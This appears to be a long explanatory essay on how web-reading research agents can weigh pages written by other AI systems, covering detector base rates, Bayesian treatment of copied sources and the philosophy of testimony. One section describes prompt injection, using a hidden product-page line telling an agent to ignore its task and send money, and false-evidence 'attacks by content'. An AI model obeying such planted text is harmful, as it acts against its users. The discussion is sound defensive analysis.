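# How AI Agents Should Weigh Web Pages Written by Other AI Agents

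## Agents that read the web and agents that write it

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs its own web searches, reads the pages it finds and writes an answer or report with citations. *QUEST* (2026), which introduces a family of open models for this work, also describes splitting a complex request into smaller goals as part of the job. Consumer services such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews do a shorter version of this, usually called AI search. All of these systems draw on the open web, where language models now write a large share of the articles. An agent therefore often reads text that another AI system wrote, and its builders have to decide how much the agent should trust that text.

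Suppose someone asks a research agent for the best dehumidifier for a damp basement, and all ten pages it retrieves put the same machine first. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the pages are based on their own measurements. Those two are from magazines whose staff ran the machines and measured the water. Another two are blogs that copied their ranking from the magazines, and one is the manufacturer's own "top ten" list. The other five began months earlier, when five site owners each asked a chatbot the same question, told it to expand its answer into an article and published the result.

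Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulate this route from answer to article to source. The outcome depends heavily on chance, because a model draws each answer at random from a range of probable ones and so names some candidates every time and others only occasionally. In their example, a model asked to name the best basketball player ever will probably always include Michael Jordan and LeBron James, and occasionally Hakeem Olajuwon or Larry Bird. If the few answers that people turn into articles happen to favour Olajuwon, later answers draw on those articles and Bird can drop out, although nobody has learned anything new about either player.

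Companies also post ranking lists that promote their own products in the hope that chatbots will cite them, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes. The industry calls this generative engine optimization. False claims can also spread unintentionally. TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* describes how the researcher Daniel Griffin posted two chatbot falsehoods on a blog as examples of misinformation, and another chatbot then picked them up through search.

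An agent (or its builder) has three responses to a page of doubtful value:

- Discounting means giving the page less weight in the answer, down to none at all.
- Flagging means passing a warning to the user or to a later step of the process.
- Corroborating means looking for support from a source that did not get the claim from the same place.

Discounting a page takes little effort, but it loses information whenever the page was right. Flagging the page leaves the judgement to someone else, who may have less time for it than the agent had. Corroborating it takes more searching and reading, and most of the difficulty is in finding sources that are independent. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to check important information in more than one place. That advice is sensible but incomplete, because the ten dehumidifier pages would satisfy it without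 being independent.

### From question to cited answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI search as a chain of steps. The system rewrites the question, a search backend retrieves candidate pages, a ranking component scores them, and a language model writes a cited answer from the passages it receives. There are six steps if selection and citation are counted separately. The options for handling a doubtful page change along the way.

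An agent starts a web search by rewriting the question as search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, then may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. A question about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google, in its guide for website owners, calls its own version "query fan-out". Given a question about a weedy lawn, the model generates concurrent searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The agent has no pages to discount or flag yet, but the wording of its queries still matters a good deal. "Best dehumidifier 2026" will probably return lists, while a query for litres per day at a stated temperature is more likely to find someone who took a measurement.

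Retrieval selects pages from an index, so a page outside the index cannot be retrieved. Search companies exclude spam from their indexes, but they do not exclude pages just because AI wrote them. Google (2023) permits AI-generated content unless its primary purpose is to manipulate search rankings. A dull, unchecked article that a model wrote for some other purpose can therefore enter the index on the same terms as a magazine's product test.

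Discounting a page at the ranking step means lowering its score, which makes the page less likely to reach the model. Liu's team describes the scores as covering both relevance and credibility. The standard can also vary by subject. Google sets a higher bar for sources on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critically important. For many of those queries it also flags its AI Overviews, telling people when to seek expert advice or verify what they read.

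Selection determines which ranked pages the model reads in full. The research agent in *MuninAI* (2026) retrieves roughly 100 candidates and picks 25 to 30. Selection seems the natural stage at which to deal with copies. If six pages contain the same ranking, share a set of phrases and lack the same test data, the agent can read one and use the other five places for different pages.

In the synthesis step, the system places the selected passages in a language model's input and the model answers from them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. In the plain version that Druck and Smith use, the model receives numbered passages with instructions to answer thoroughly from them and to cite each one that informed the answer. The instructions don't include trusting some passages more than others, so any discounting happens inside the model, where neither the user nor the builder can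 easily see it. A builder can add requirements, such as the rule in *MuninAI* that the synthesis must report disagreement between sources instead of silently averaging their values. That is a good rule, but it would not help with the dehumidifier, because the ten pages do not contradict each other.

Citation is the last step, and it is usually where users see flags about sources. *MuninAI* records beside each citation whether the agent read the full text, an abstract or only a snippet, so users can tell when an answer "based on 100 sources" rests on 30 full texts and 70 abstracts. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announces a mark that helps users spot links from sites they have already chosen. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, which can reveal a misquotation but not an error in the source itself.

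An AI search service may go through this chain once or twice, whereas a research agent can repeat it many times. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such agents, divides their work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The agent in *MuninAI* keeps its plan as a list of sub-questions, each with notes, evidence and a status of open, resolved or unresolvable. With such a plan, an agent halfway through the dehumidifier report could add the sub-question "who has measured this machine's output?", return to the rewriting step and search again. If it finds no answer, it can mark the sub-question unresolvable and tell the user. An agent needs to be able to go back like this to corroborate, but it can discount and flag in a single pass.

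### Four questions inside "written by AI"

Asking whether AI wrote a page involves at least four separate questions: who produced the words, who supplied the ideas, whether anyone checked the claims, and what the publisher wanted.

The answers come apart easily. Imagine a doctor who keeps rough notes on how patients tolerate a drug, has a language model turn them into readable prose, corrects the result line by line and posts it for patients. Beside it, put one of the dehumidifier lists from the opening case. A model produced the words of both. Two human-written pages complete the comparison:

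| Page | Words | Ideas | Checking | Publisher's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's notes that a model polished | Model | Doctor's own observations | Doctor, line by line | Inform patients |
| Unreviewed product list | Model | Earlier pages, by way of a chatbot | Nobody | Advertising income |
| Paid testimonial | Freelance writer | Manufacturer | Nobody | Sell the product |
| Magazine test | Staff writer | Staff measurements | Editor | Keep subscribers |

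A machine-written page is one whose words came mostly from a language model, regardless of who supplied the ideas or checked the result. By that definition, the doctor's page and the product list are machine-written, while the paid testimonial and the magazine test are not. Almost nobody would group them that way when deciding what to believe. An agent that discounted every machine-written page would discount the doctor's page but not the paid testimonial.

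Existing schemes for describing AI's part in a text separate some of these questions. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* presents a voluntary questionnaire that asks how much of the work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the final version, but not about motive. Google's advice to publishers includes motive in its "who, how and why" questions and calls "why" "perhaps the most important question to answer about your content", as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Google's guide for website owners also addresses where the ideas come from, contrasting a first-hand review, which adds someone's experience, with a summary that restates other pages.

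The four answers are related, because a language model makes it easy to publish a page that nobody has checked. Machine wording is therefore probably some evidence of missing checks. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often machine wording appears on bad pages than on good ones.

### Instructions and false evidence

The publisher's aim matters most when the publisher is trying to mislead an agent, which can be done in two different ways. In prompt injection, a page contains text that the agent should read only as data but obeys as an instruction. For example, a line hidden in a product page might tell the agent to ignore its task and send money to a certain account. The other way is what *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) calls an "attack by content", in which the page contains no instructions but supplies false, slanted or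 incomplete information that the agent reads as ordinary evidence.

Two examples from Schlichtkrull show how similar an honest offer and an attack can look. In both, a website sells airline tickets for £100. In the first, the seller also tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, an instruction that a filter looking for commands in retrieved text could catch. In the second, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is true, the offer is excellent and the agent should take it, but if it is a lie, the same text is an attack. The agent can't tell which it is from the text alone, so it has to check other evidence, such as earlier customers' reports about refunds.

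According to The Decoder, researchers at Google DeepMind similarly distinguish between traps that hide commands from human readers and traps that skew an agent's reasoning with emotional or authoritative-sounding content.

False evidence is the main concern with machine-written pages, partly because an agent cannot refuse every claim it reads. It can, at least in principle, refuse every instruction from a web page and still do its job, but that job is to collect claims. As Schlichtkrull puts it, "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug". Planting false evidence also takes very little access. The publisher Liu and colleagues describe registers ordinary accounts on public platforms and posts there, without access to the search index, the ranking system or the model. False evidence can also arise without an attacker. Three of the four groups behind the dehumidifier pages (the chatbot users, the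 copying bloggers and the magazines) did not mean to deceive anyone, but an agent that counts their pages as separate findings will still be overconfident.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Of the four questions, only who produced the words might be answered from the text alone. A detector is a program that tries to answer it by estimating whether a language model wrote a given text. Interpreting its output requires three numbers. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake. The base rate, which doesn't depend on the detector, is the share of pages of a given kind that are machine-written.

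In an example with invented figures, models wrote 40 of 100 product-review pages and people wrote the other 60. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate flags 36 of the machine-written pages and 6 of the human-written ones. About 86% of the 42 flagged pages are therefore machine-written, as are 4 of the 58 unflagged pages.

If the same detector is run on 100 pages from hospital doctors, of which models wrote 10 and people wrote 90, it flags 9 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. Half of its flags are now wrong. The detector works as well as before, and its flags are less reliable only because machine-written pages are rarer in this set.

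In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged pages that are really machine-written is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

An agent that treats every flag alike will therefore be too harsh on the doctors or too lenient on the product reviews. Testers can estimate $d$ and $f$ by running a detector on texts of known origin. Estimating the base rate $b$ requires measuring the web itself, separately for each kind of page the agent is likely to meet.

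## How much of the web, and of what AI systems cite, is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about a quarter of the web's text pages contained text that a language model wrote or edited. Other recent measurements range from 10% to 50%. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, so the most useful base rate for a builder is the one measured on pages like those the agent reads.

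### Old pages and new pages

The lowest figure comes from a study for the Pew Research Center. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures the open web roughly once a month. Each page was run through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages scored 0.2 or more, the threshold for meaningful signs of AI writing or editing.

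A snapshot mixes new pages with pages that haven't changed in years. When the Pew team looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the share rose to 35%. That figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random subset.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph from each page's oldest saved copy through Pangram's commercial detector. The match with Pew's 35% is partly a coincidence, since Pew's figure pools three and a half years of pages and this one covers a few months.

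The highest figure is for new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl and averages the results of three commercial detectors. The machine-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 49.6% in early 2025, then barely changed, at 49.9% in early 2026. The sample leaves out shop pages, forums and contact pages. A higher share is unsurprising, because people ask chatbots to write articles more often than any other kind of website content.

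*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites instead of pages. It ran the detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and classified the site from the spread of scores, which cancels out many of the detector's mistakes on single pages. Of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of machine-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The paper calls this a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

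| Study | What it counted | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's launch | Open Pangram | 35% |
| He and Govindan | Whole English sites, January–July 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | 24% |
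| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | 49.9% |

The studies also treat mixed authorship differently. The doctor's notes that a model polished would probably count as AI text for Pew, Visokay's team and Dolezal's team. He and Govindan tried to leave such cases out, and tested their classifier on 328 sites whose human text a model had rewritten. It wrongly labelled at most three of them in any trial. This choice probably moves the totals by only a few points. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of articles and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. (It is possible that mixed writing is common and detectors are bad at recognising it. Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had then edited.)

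### Why the same detector gives 10% and 33%

Pew and Visokay's team got very different results even though both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the summer of 2026. Pew put the machine-written share of English pages at 10%, while Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8% for pages only in English and 20.2% for pages that combine English with another language.

Part of the gap is a correction for detector error. Visokay's team treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a false positive, used collections of known AI text to estimate how much the detectors miss, and adjusted the totals for both. A rough version of the same correction can be applied to Pew's figure. If Open Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human pages, as Pew's early snapshots suggest, and catches about 72% of machine-written ones, as it did on one of the benchmarks that Visokay's team used, then a flagged share of 10%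 implies a true share of

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.72 - 0.01} \approx 13\%$$

The choice of pages probably accounts for more of the difference. Visokay's team kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes pages such as login screens and menus. About 58% of archived pages are that long. Pew describes no such minimum. If 58% of the pages in Pew's sample were also that long, and all the flagged pages were among them, about 22% of those longer pages would be flagged.

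The rest may come from the detector's settings. On pages from before ChatGPT, it flagged about 1% of Pew's sample but 4.5% of the English-only pages in the larger study, so Visokay's team was using settings that flag more pages, whether human- or machine-written. Their correction is meant to remove the extra false positives.

This reconciliation is approximate, but it suggests that the higher figure is the better starting point for a research agent, which mostly reads pages with a few paragraphs of prose. Pew's 10% covers all the pages a crawler finds, including many that an agent would never take a claim from.

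### A flat share of new articles and a growing share of the web

Graphite reports that the machine-written share of new articles has plateaued, whereas Visokay's team reports that the share of everything online is growing faster. That overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two findings are partly compatible because they cover different sets of pages.

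Suppose that each year new pages replace a fraction $r$ of the archive, that a share $n$ of the new pages is machine-written, and that the existing share is $s$. The yearly change is then roughly

$$\Delta s = r\,(n - s)$$

With $n$ fixed at one half, $s$ keeps rising towards one half, but it should rise more slowly as it gets closer. If $r$ is 0.2, $s$ grows by 9 points a year when it is at 5% and by only 5 points when it is at 25%. Some of the measured acceleration may come from 2023 and 2024, when $n$ was still climbing. It would be surprising if that explained all of it, particularly for English-only pages, where the pace went from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

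A likely explanation is that machine writing has spread to pages that Graphite does not count. Visokay's team ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how well linked those are. The two lowest-ranked groups account for nearly four-fifths of the increase since December 2021. They consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The owners of these sites have service descriptions and "about us" pages to fill, few of which would count as articles.

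### Base rates for different kinds of page

The ending of a web address is one easy way to get a more specific base rate than the average for the whole web, and both large studies agree on the order:

| Domain ending | Flagged in early 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | Estimated in August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% | 79% |
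| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% | 61% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% | 37% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% | 36% |

The last column applies the previous section's formula and hypothetical detector (90% detection rate, 10% false-positive rate) to the August estimates. A flag would be right about four times in five on a .com page, but only slightly more than one time in three on a .gov page. With Pew's lower base rate for .gov, it would be right less than one time in ten. Pew's .gov rate is imprecise because it comes from only about five flagged pages out of 669, but both studies show a large difference between .gov and .com.

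The estimated AI-written share also varies with how central a domain is in the web's link network, from 11.6% on the most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's site, to 27.5% on the least central. The pattern barely changes when Visokay's team gives every group the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings, so it isn't just a by-product of those differences. Pages with no English have a lower estimated share, 17.0%, but this is one of the study's weaker numbers. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in testing, so the estimate depends heavily on the correction for detection errors.

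AI use is relatively low in news. Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay's team, audited 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

Mostly machine-written sites also differ in purpose. He and Govindan found that they sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and are less often personal or organisational. They are also less likely to try to keep readers through subscriptions or similar means, and appear to earn their money from one-off visits. Many share an owner, so five product lists found for the dehumidifier question on five domains could come from one company, and the same chatbot may also have written them.

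### What AI search services cite

A search engine filters the web before an agent sees any of it, so the AI-generated share of cited pages could be well above or below the share of the web as a whole. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured the share of cited pages for questions about politics, health and the environment. They typed 712 questions into the ordinary user interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 distinct cited URLs. Their program could extract text from 72.9% of these, and Pangram classified about 16% of the pages with extractable text as AI-generated.

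The other 27.1% included PDFs, videos and pages that had disappeared. The share among all cited sources would be about 12% if none of those were machine-written and 39% if all of them were. The true share is probably much nearer 12%. The 16% figure applies only to readable web pages, and it may be too low even for those. In a separate check on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram missed 31%.

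The share was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. By subject, it was highest for health, at 16.3% of all cited addresses, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11.1%.

Druck and Smith got a much higher percentage for ChatGPT. They collected the references it gave for about 1,000 questions. GPTZero labelled 38.9% of the references as AI or mixed in January 2026, and 42.7% of a new set in June.

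The type of question explains much of the difference from 7%. Most of Druck and Smith's questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Marketers write pages for these questions, and the flagged share for them was 41.1% in January and 45.8% in June. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. The January share was therefore about twice as high for comparison questions as for general ones, with the same service and detector. Questions about health and politics also lead to different kinds of sources. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, government sites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited domains, and Wikipedia received another 15%.

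The remaining difference has several possible causes. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out the pages that Pangram labeled "possibly AI", but these were only 1.4% of the total. To avoid exaggerating, they also chose the detector that missed slightly more AI text in their test. Their percentage for ChatGPT appears to include unreadable sources in its base, which lowers it. None of these looks large enough to explain the gap between 7% and 39% without the change in questions.

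These results are hard to reconcile with another claim by Graphite, that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. Graphite bases this claim on a separate study of its own, and suggests that the AI-written share of new articles stopped growing because publishers noticed the poor results. The company sells search marketing to clients such as Adobe and Webflow, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that cheap, mass-produced articles do not work. Druck and Smith also work there, and their finding goes against that interest, which is a reason to take it more seriously.

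A weaker version of the claim has some support for questions about politics, health and the environment. The 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found is about half the share that Visokay's team estimated for English-only pages, so search may be filtering out some machine-written text, or favouring old and well-linked sites that contain less of it. But for "best product" questions, ChatGPT cites machine-written pages at least as often as it would if it picked English pages at random. Machine-written sites also appear in traditional search results. When He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the questions had at least one such site in the top 20 results.

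The audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos suggests that blocking a list of bad sites would catch very little AI-generated text. They found at least one AI-generated source on 1,754 domains, and two-thirds of those domains had exactly one. The 35 domains with the most accounted for only a quarter of the total. One of them, factually.co, describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, and an agent could reasonably treat it as another chatbot's answer. But flagged sources also turned up on the US government's archive of biomedical papers, which it would be absurd to block. Some of those may be papers by researchers who did the research and then had a model improve their English.

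### Whether machine-written pages are less accurate

These percentages would matter little to an agent if machine-written pages were as reliable as human-written ones on the same subject, though copies would still be a problem. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the spread of AI content was bringing more false information and found no sign of it, although most of the US adults they surveyed thought it was.

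For the test, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the first 6,000 characters of each page and extracted up to five checkable factual claims. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence on claims from five articles each and marked every claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or facing conflicting evidence. For each month, the researchers compared the share of claims that were refuted with the amount of AI text in the sample. If AI text brings errors with it, the two should rise together. The correlation was −0.19, which is slightly in the opposite direction and well within what chance would produce (p = 0.27).

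This is weak evidence that accuracy is unaffected, because the test was unlikely to detect a difference of a plausible size. Fifty people with five articles each cover at most 250 articles, which is seven to eight articles a month and at most about 38 claims. Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% of claims on machine-written pages are false. As the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. That adds about two-thirds of a false claim to each month's 38, which random monthly variation would hide.

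Another weakness of the comparison by month is that AI text increased fairly steadily between 2022 and 2025, so anything else that changed on the web over that period could hide an effect of AI text or be mistaken for one. Sorting the same claims by who wrote the page, instead of by when it appeared, would have been a more sensitive test.

Only refuted claims counted as errors. If a product list invents a figure for how much water a dehumidifier removes, and nobody has published a measurement, a careful checker will mark the claim as lacking evidence rather than refuted. A model's inventions about obscure subjects will probably be marked the same way, and they are also the hardest for an agent to catch.

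The same study did find differences in tone and variety, and for these the researchers compared the two kinds of page directly. Positive sentiment averaged 0.70 for AI-generated or AI-assisted pages and 0.34 for the others. An agent that reads mostly machine-written reviews may therefore form too favourable a view, even if no sentence in them is false. I expect this to matter most for questions about drawbacks, side effects and complaints.

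Machine-written pages were also more alike in content than other pages. The average similarity between two of them was 0.070, against 0.053 between two others, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Both numbers are low because the researchers paired pages at random, and most pairs are unrelated. The difference could mean that machine-written pages express fewer distinct opinions, as Dolezal's team suggests, or only that they cover fewer subjects, for example if many are about marketing or home improvement. Telling which is true would require comparing pages on the same subject. The study found no significant change in how varied writing styles were, how often pages linked to outside sources, or how repetitive the text was.

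The citation audits do not establish whether machine-written pages are less accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos expected AI-generated sources to be of lower quality on average, but left the accuracy of the cited pages to future work. Builders therefore cannot get a likelihood ratio for machine wording from these studies, and the null result does not imply that the ratio is one.

A better test would check claims from machine-written and human pages on the same subjects and from similar publishers. Without that matching, it would partly measure differences between types of publisher, such as shops and universities. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one, researchers would need only about 430 claims from each group, or somewhat more because claims on the same page tend to be right or wrong together.

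## What a machine-written page is worth as evidence

Probability theory can't supply the missing likelihood ratio for machine wording, but it shows what that number would have to measure and when an agent can do without it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. (Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a claim are the same as a probability of 80%.) For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

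$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\lnot H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\lnot H)}$$

Suppose an agent with even odds on whether a dehumidifier removes at least 20 litres a day finds a page claiming that it does. If pages like this one are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the page would contain that claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 4, which raises the agent's even odds to 4 to 1. A more sceptical agent that started at 1 to 9 would end at 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

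A detailed, confident page can still have a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The manufacturer would put its own machine first in its "top ten" list whether or not it was the best, so that ranking is no evidence either way.

### When authorship stops mattering

Under Bayes' rule, who or what wrote a page matters only if it changes how likely the page is to make a claim when the claim is true or when it is false. In practice, authorship affects these likelihoods through the page's accuracy, its independence from other pages, and its publisher's incentives.

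Incentives matter because they affect a page's accuracy, but they should be considered separately because their effect varies from claim to claim. A manufacturer's page is probably right about a machine's voltage and uninformative about whether the machine is the best on the market. If the manufacturer admits on the same page that the machine is noisy, that is strong evidence that it is, because the manufacturer would be unlikely to publish this if it were false.

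Once an agent knows these three things, learning who wrote the page adds nothing. This is called "screening off". The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates it with a sprinkler that makes a sidewalk slippery and is more likely to run at night. The sidewalk is therefore more likely to be slippery at night, but someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the sidewalk from the time of day.

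In an invented example, checked web pages are right 90% of the time and unchecked ones 60% of the time, whoever wrote them. People check a smaller share of the machine-written pages, so those pages are right less often overall.

| | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages that somebody checked | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio if the agent knows only the author | 1.9 | 3.5 |
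| Likelihood ratio if the agent knows that somebody checked | 9 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio if the agent knows that nobody checked | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent could instead apply a flat discount, such as halving the likelihood ratio of every machine-written page. This is reasonable because agents often cannot find out whether anyone checked a page, and in this example halving is about right when the agent has no other information about it. But the discount should disappear as the agent learns more. If the agent finds that a doctor corrected the page line by line, it should use a likelihood ratio of 9, because halving it would penalise the doctor for other publishers' carelessness.

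A flat discount also fails to account for copies. If an agent cuts the ratio for each of the five chatbot-written dehumidifier lists from 4 to 2 but treats the lists as independent, their combined ratio is still $2^5 = 32$, which outweighs the 16 from two magazines that ran their own tests. If all five lists repeat one answer from one chatbot, they should count as a single page.

A more serious objection to the claim that authorship becomes irrelevant is that a model's mistakes may be harder to notice than a person's. The example assumes that checking works equally well on both kinds of text. If it doesn't, knowing that somebody checked the page would not be enough, and the agent would need to know how accurate checked machine-written pages are. That would justify giving those pages less weight, but how much less would have to be determined by measuring their errors.

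### A second page that may be a copy

Suppose the agent finds a second page that makes the same claim about the dehumidifier, also from a source that is right 80% of the time. If the two pages are independent, their ratios multiply to $4\times4=16$, and an agent that began with even odds is now 94% confident.

Now suppose there is a probability $c$ that the second publisher simply copied the first page. Otherwise the second publisher investigated independently, with the same accuracy $a$. The likelihood ratio for the pair is

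$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{c+(1-c)\,a}{c+(1-c)(1-a)}$$

With $a=0.8$ and $c=0.9$, both pages make the claim with probability $0.8\times0.98=0.784$ if it is true and $0.2\times0.92=0.184$ if it is false. The ratio is about 4.3, so the second page raises the agent's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

The formula assumes that two mistaken pages always make the same mistake. This is true for a yes-or-no question, but not for a question with many possible answers. Suppose that any of eleven dehumidifiers is equally likely to be the best, and a mistaken page is equally likely to name any of the ten wrong ones. Two independent pages that are both wrong will name the same machine only one time in ten, so their agreement gives odds of 160 to 1 that they are right. If there is a 90% chance that one page copied the other, the odds are still about 4.3 to 1, because a copied mistake always matches the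 original. Copying therefore weakens agreement as evidence more when a question has many possible answers.

*Testimony* (2003), a chapter in *Bayesian Epistemology* by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, describes "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. A less plausible report from several independent witnesses can justify more confidence than a more plausible one. If two people who have never met both describe a burglar with a parrot, the parrot is probably real. On the web, however, an odd detail that appears on two pages is also good evidence that one publisher copied the other. An agent has to decide whether the pages are independent before it treats the shared detail as support.

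Copying makes agreement more common whether the claim is true or false. In the yes-or-no example, it raises the probability of agreement on a true claim from 0.64 to 0.784, and on a false one from 0.04 to 0.184. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) uses this point against Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof assumed that more and less autonomous experts were equally likely to agree on a truth, so any extra agreement among the less autonomous had to be on falsehoods. Wright concludes that independence does not guarantee reliability without some further claim about how the experts reason. Here, that claim is that the copier reproduces truths and errors alike.

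### Whether a copied opinion can still count

The philosophical argument about counting opinions goes back to Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. A larger group does not always give the novice more reason to accept its view. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so additional followers give the novice no further reason to believe it too. The same applies to a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

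Goldman's test is whether the second source, $Y$, is more likely to agree with the first, $X$, when the claim is true than when it is false:

$$P(Y\mid X,H)>P(Y\mid X,\lnot H)$$

If the two probabilities are equal, $Y$ is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" and adds no weight. Even someone who follows $X$ only 40% of the time can be one, provided they are equally likely to follow $X$ whether the claim is true or false. In the copying example, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.92, so the second page adds only a little weight.

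$Y$ can pass this test comfortably by reaching the claim without relying on $X$, such as through a separate experiment, or by examining $X$'s reasons and looking for errors that $X$ missed. A site owner who pastes in a chatbot's answer does neither.

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. *What to Believe Now* (Alexandra, 2014), a review of Coady's later book, explains the main argument, which is that people can be good at recognising who knows a subject, so their choice of whom to follow is itself evidence. By this reasoning, the two blogs that copied the magazines' rankings add evidence if their owners compared several sources and could tell that the magazines had tested properly, but almost none if they copied the first search result.

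Coady makes a similar case for rumours, because people pass on the plausible ones and drop the rest. Alexandra is unconvinced, because a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible. Research has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, and to become more accurate as they spread. But the people who hear them have a stake in the truth, some colleagues know the facts, and anyone who spreads nonsense loses credibility. The owner of an anonymous product site has much weaker reasons to be careful.

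In her 2013 objection, Jennifer Lackey goes further and rejects the principle that dependent opinions add no support. Barnett replies to her objection in *Belief Dependence* with an exam case in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Lackey points out that Chad may have checked the answer first. Suppose Beth is right 80% of the time, and Chad catches and corrects half of her mistakes without spoiling any right answers. They then agree on a true claim with probability 0.8 and on a false one with probability 0.1. The ratio is 8, which is twice the ratio for a blind copy (4) and half the ratio for an independent answer (16).

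Barnett accepts that a checked copy counts as evidence, but keeps the principle by defining dependence in terms of prediction. One opinion is completely dependent on another if an observer who knew how both people work could be certain in advance that they would agree. Chad's checking makes disagreement possible, so Chad's agreement is informative.

This definition also covers sources that never copied each other. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. The five site owners who consulted a chatbot are in much the same position if they all used the same model.

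A chatbot's answers vary from one request to the next, but being hard to predict with certainty doesn't make them independent. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and gives the opposite of Beth's answer if it lands on six, but otherwise copies her. Someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether the die landed on six. Random variation in a chatbot's wording or choices can be uninformative in the same way.

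### Witnesses, and instruments that may be broken

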